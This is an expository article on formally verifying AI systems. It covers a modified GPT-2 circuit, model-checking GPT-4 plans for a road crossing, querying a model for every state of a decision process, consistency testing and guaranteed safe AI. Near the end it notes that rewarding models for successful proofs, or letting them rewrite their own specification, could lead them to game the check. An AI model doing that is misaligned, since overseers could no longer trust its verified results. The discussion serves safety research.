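*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies GPT-2 to make it easier to verify. The researchers replaced a mechanism that handles quotation marks with a small symbolic program, then adjusted the model under a constraint meant to prevent new routes around the program. They proved three properties of the resulting three-connection circuit over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts: it matches the program, each connection is necessary, and its answers withstand small changes in internal values. Running the model on every prompt would have been enough to check the first property. The researchers state that the result does not verify unmodified GPT-2.

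Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind the verifier NeuralSAT, are working towards a way to bound large GPT models; Ladner and colleagues cite their 2026 paper on ZonoGPT. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that solvers and bounding methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The GPT-2 results make this conceivable, but they are still far from verifying what a deployed chatbot will tell its users.

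### Checking a plan instead of the model

Engineers can verify a plan written by a language model without analysing the model. Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024), in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, demonstrate this with the task of crossing a road at a traffic light. They asked GPT-4 for the steps, and it listed approaching the crossing, waiting for the light to turn green and crossing. They then asked for the precondition and effect of each action. The precondition for crossing was that the agent is at the crossing and the light is green.

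Their program turns these answers into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each step becomes a state, and the agent stays in it until the condition for the next action holds. A second automaton describes the environment with three facts: whether the agent is at the crossing, whether the light is green, and whether the agent has reached the other side. The program combines the two automata by pairing their states. Four plan states and at most eight environment states give at most 32 pairs, so a computer can easily check them all.

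The requirement is written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In words, it is "always, not (crossing and the light is not green)". A model checker, a program that searches every sequence of states for a violation, confirmed that the plan meets the requirement from every possible starting state. If GPT-4 had left the green light out of the precondition, the checker would have returned a counterexample in which the agent reaches the crossing and crosses on red. Without "always", the formula would apply only to the first moment, and a plan that crossed on red later would pass.

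The plan refers to a green light, which the agent can detect only through its camera. Yang and colleagues therefore used an image model, Grounded-SAM, to score how well each statement matches the current image. A statement counts as true if it scores above 0.45 and false if it scores below 0.2. Otherwise it counts as uncertain, and the agent waits. In one of their image sequences, Grounded-SAM mistook a red light for a green one, but the score was only 0.4, so the agent did not cross.

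On a set of driving images, at least 97.5% of the readings that counted as true or false were correct. If the plan is safe whenever all its readings are correct, the probability of a safe run with N readings is at least 0.975^N, which falls below one half at 28 readings. The road crossing took five readings, so its bound is 88.1%. In a second task, a robot arm had to clear red blocks from a table without removing yellow ones. That took three readings, for a bound of 92.7%.

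A 12% chance of crossing on red is unacceptable, although the true risk may be much lower than this upper bound. The 97.5% figure also comes from images of various objects, including cars and crosswalks, so the accuracy for the colour of a traffic light could be different. The multiplication assumes the readings are independent, but without that assumption the guarantee for five readings would only fall to 87.5%.

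A more serious limitation is that the environment model contains no cars, so the plan would pass the check even if drivers regularly ignored red lights. Showing that the pedestrian is safe would require adding an assumption about drivers to the environment model, and GPT-4's plan would probably need a step for looking both ways.

### Asking the model about every state

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making Of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that checks a language model's choices. The task must be a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and, for each action, the probabilities of the possible next states. The tool describes a state in words, asks the language model what to do and extracts an action from the reply. It repeats this for the states that the action could lead to, until it has covered every state the language model can reach. The model checker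 Storm then calculates whether the system meets a requirement such as "the probability of a collision is below 1%".

If a robot and a person move around a grid of 100 squares, there are 10,000 combinations of positions, so the tool needs at most 10,000 replies from the model. It does not have to bound anything inside the network, and the embedding gap does not arise because the tool writes every prompt the model receives. The tool can therefore check a language model of any size, provided that the budget covers the queries.

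The result holds only for those exact prompts, and only if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Many systems choose tokens partly at random, so engineers would have to turn off the randomness or include the probabilities in the analysis. "Memoryless" in the title means that each decision depends only on the current state. If the robot's prompt also included the four previous states, there could be up to 10^20 prompts. For an agent that reads web pages or email, the possible prompts can't be listed.

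### Testing whether answers are consistent

Users expect a model to give the same answer however they word a question. A verifier can't check this relational property without a definition of "the same question". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that no adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning exists yet. For now, people can only measure consistency by testing.

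A test needs a baseline because a model that chooses tokens at random can answer differently even when the wording stays the same. Suppose testers ask 1,000 questions in two wordings each and get conflicting answers to 8% of them, but repeating the same wording also produces conflicts on 5%. Most of the inconsistency then probably comes from randomness. The 8% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 10%.

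Testers can also ask questions whose answers should differ, such as "Is this dose above the limit?" and "Is this dose within the limit?" A model that always answers "yes" would pass a test of consistency across paraphrases but fail this one every time. Neither test shows that an answer is correct, because a model can be consistently wrong.

Test results apply to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, but attackers do not choose their questions that way. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, researchers published more than 400 papers on attacks against language models and more than 200 on defences between 2023 and 2025. New attacks also appear more often than defences are updated, so a good test result can soon be out of date.

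### Conflicts between written rules

Developers also write rules in ordinary language for how a model should behave, and such rules can conflict like any others. Suppose that a company gives its customer-service chatbot two rules:

- Always stay in the character that the company has chosen.
- If a user asks whether you are a machine, say that you are.

These two rules are compatible until the company chooses a human character and a user asks whether they are talking to a human. If both rules were formulas, a solver could find this case. When rules are written in ordinary language, someone has to think of the case, or generate many scenarios and look for ones where models or human judges give different answers about what the rules require.

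Disagreement can also arise because the rules are vague rather than contradictory. "Be brief" and "be thorough" can both guide a good answer, but people will disagree about how long it should be. Vagueness and contradiction need different remedies. The company could resolve the conflict above by giving the second rule priority, but it would still have to decide whether "Are you real?" counts as asking. One of the safeNLP classifiers makes this kind of decision, and its counterexamples illustrate how hard it is to guarantee that such a classifier recognises every wording.

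### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which would apply formal verification to much more general systems. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The road-crossing example has simple versions of all three parts.

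The main objection is that nobody can build a sufficiently accurate world model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, supports combining learning with verification but describes the same problem in existing methods. Some assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, some require complete knowledge of how the environment changes, and others do not scale to large problems. Delgrange writes that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings.

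The model might have to be very accurate. If its probabilities for each step are off by at most δ, its probability of an accident within T steps can be off by as much as Tδ. To guarantee a risk below one in a million over 1,000 steps, δ must therefore be below one in a billion. Confirming this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 3 billion steps in which nothing happens that the model rules out.

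One reply is that a world model does not have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. The proof for the car in the crosswind only assumed a limit on how much the wind could shift in one step, without predicting the wind. But broad limits can make the specification impossible to meet, and in a city or an office it is unclear which quantities need limits.

A second reply is to use several models. In safe policy improvement, a method that Delgrange discusses, an agent keeps every world model consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. This protects against choosing the wrong model from the set, but not against an event that all the models leave out. The method also needs a lot of data and so far works mainly for small problems with a fixed dataset. Researchers have extended the theory to deep learning, but Delgrange says they do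 not yet have practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

Delgrange's own proposal is that agents keep measuring how reliable their world models are. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot has learned mostly from the main corridor. Its model predicts that a shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it. This seems the most promising of the replies, since it records where the model has support instead of making a claim about the whole world. It still depends on recognising when a familiar place has changed, for instance when forklifts start using the main corridor.

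Delgrange suggests that when the robot meets something new, a language model could write a new world model as a program, and a model checker would test it against the specification. The language model would use any counterexamples to revise the program. The checker can establish that the specification holds in the program's world, but not that the program describes the real warehouse. For example, a program that left out the warehouse's forklifts would pass easily. Delgrange also suggests training language models with successful verification as a reward, which could encourage them to leave out whatever makes a proof fail.

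In Delgrange's example of a blocked corridor, the language model also revises the specification. This could be reasonable if it changes only the route, but if a system can rewrite the requirement it has to meet, passing the check gives little assurance that it meets the original one. People would need to control which parts of the specification the model may change. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works outside small, well-defined environments.

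### What cheap proofs change

With AI, formal proofs take much less work to write. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) had all 64 numbered mathematical statements in their theoretical paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They ran one effort with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Daniel Zhou separately coordinated a second, which reused two components from the first. Also in 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

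Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Kleinberg and Wei's project also checked that the proofs used only standard axioms, since an extra assumption could make a false statement provable. But the kernel can't determine whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper, so the project kept separate records of how the two correspond.

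Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. A mathematician can compare that statement with its formal version in minutes. The statement for the car in the crosswind took more work because someone had to find limits for the wind and the sensor, and then work out which readings the specification must cover.

Using AI to write proofs should help with the parts of a safety argument that are already stated precisely. For example, an AI could prove that a controller with a given property keeps the car on the road, or that the program that checks a verifier's certificates is correct. More teams could then do this work. Proofs about the networks themselves may still take a lot of computation, even with AI, because some true statements about them may have no short proof.

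Requirements for a chatbot usually lack a formal statement that could be proved. To prove that a chatbot always discloses that it is a machine when a user asks, someone has to define which messages count as asking. A classifier could serve as the definition, but as with the pedestrian detector, the definition would leave out whatever the classifier failed to recognise. An AI could suggest a better definition, but people would have to judge whether it covers the questions users actually ask.
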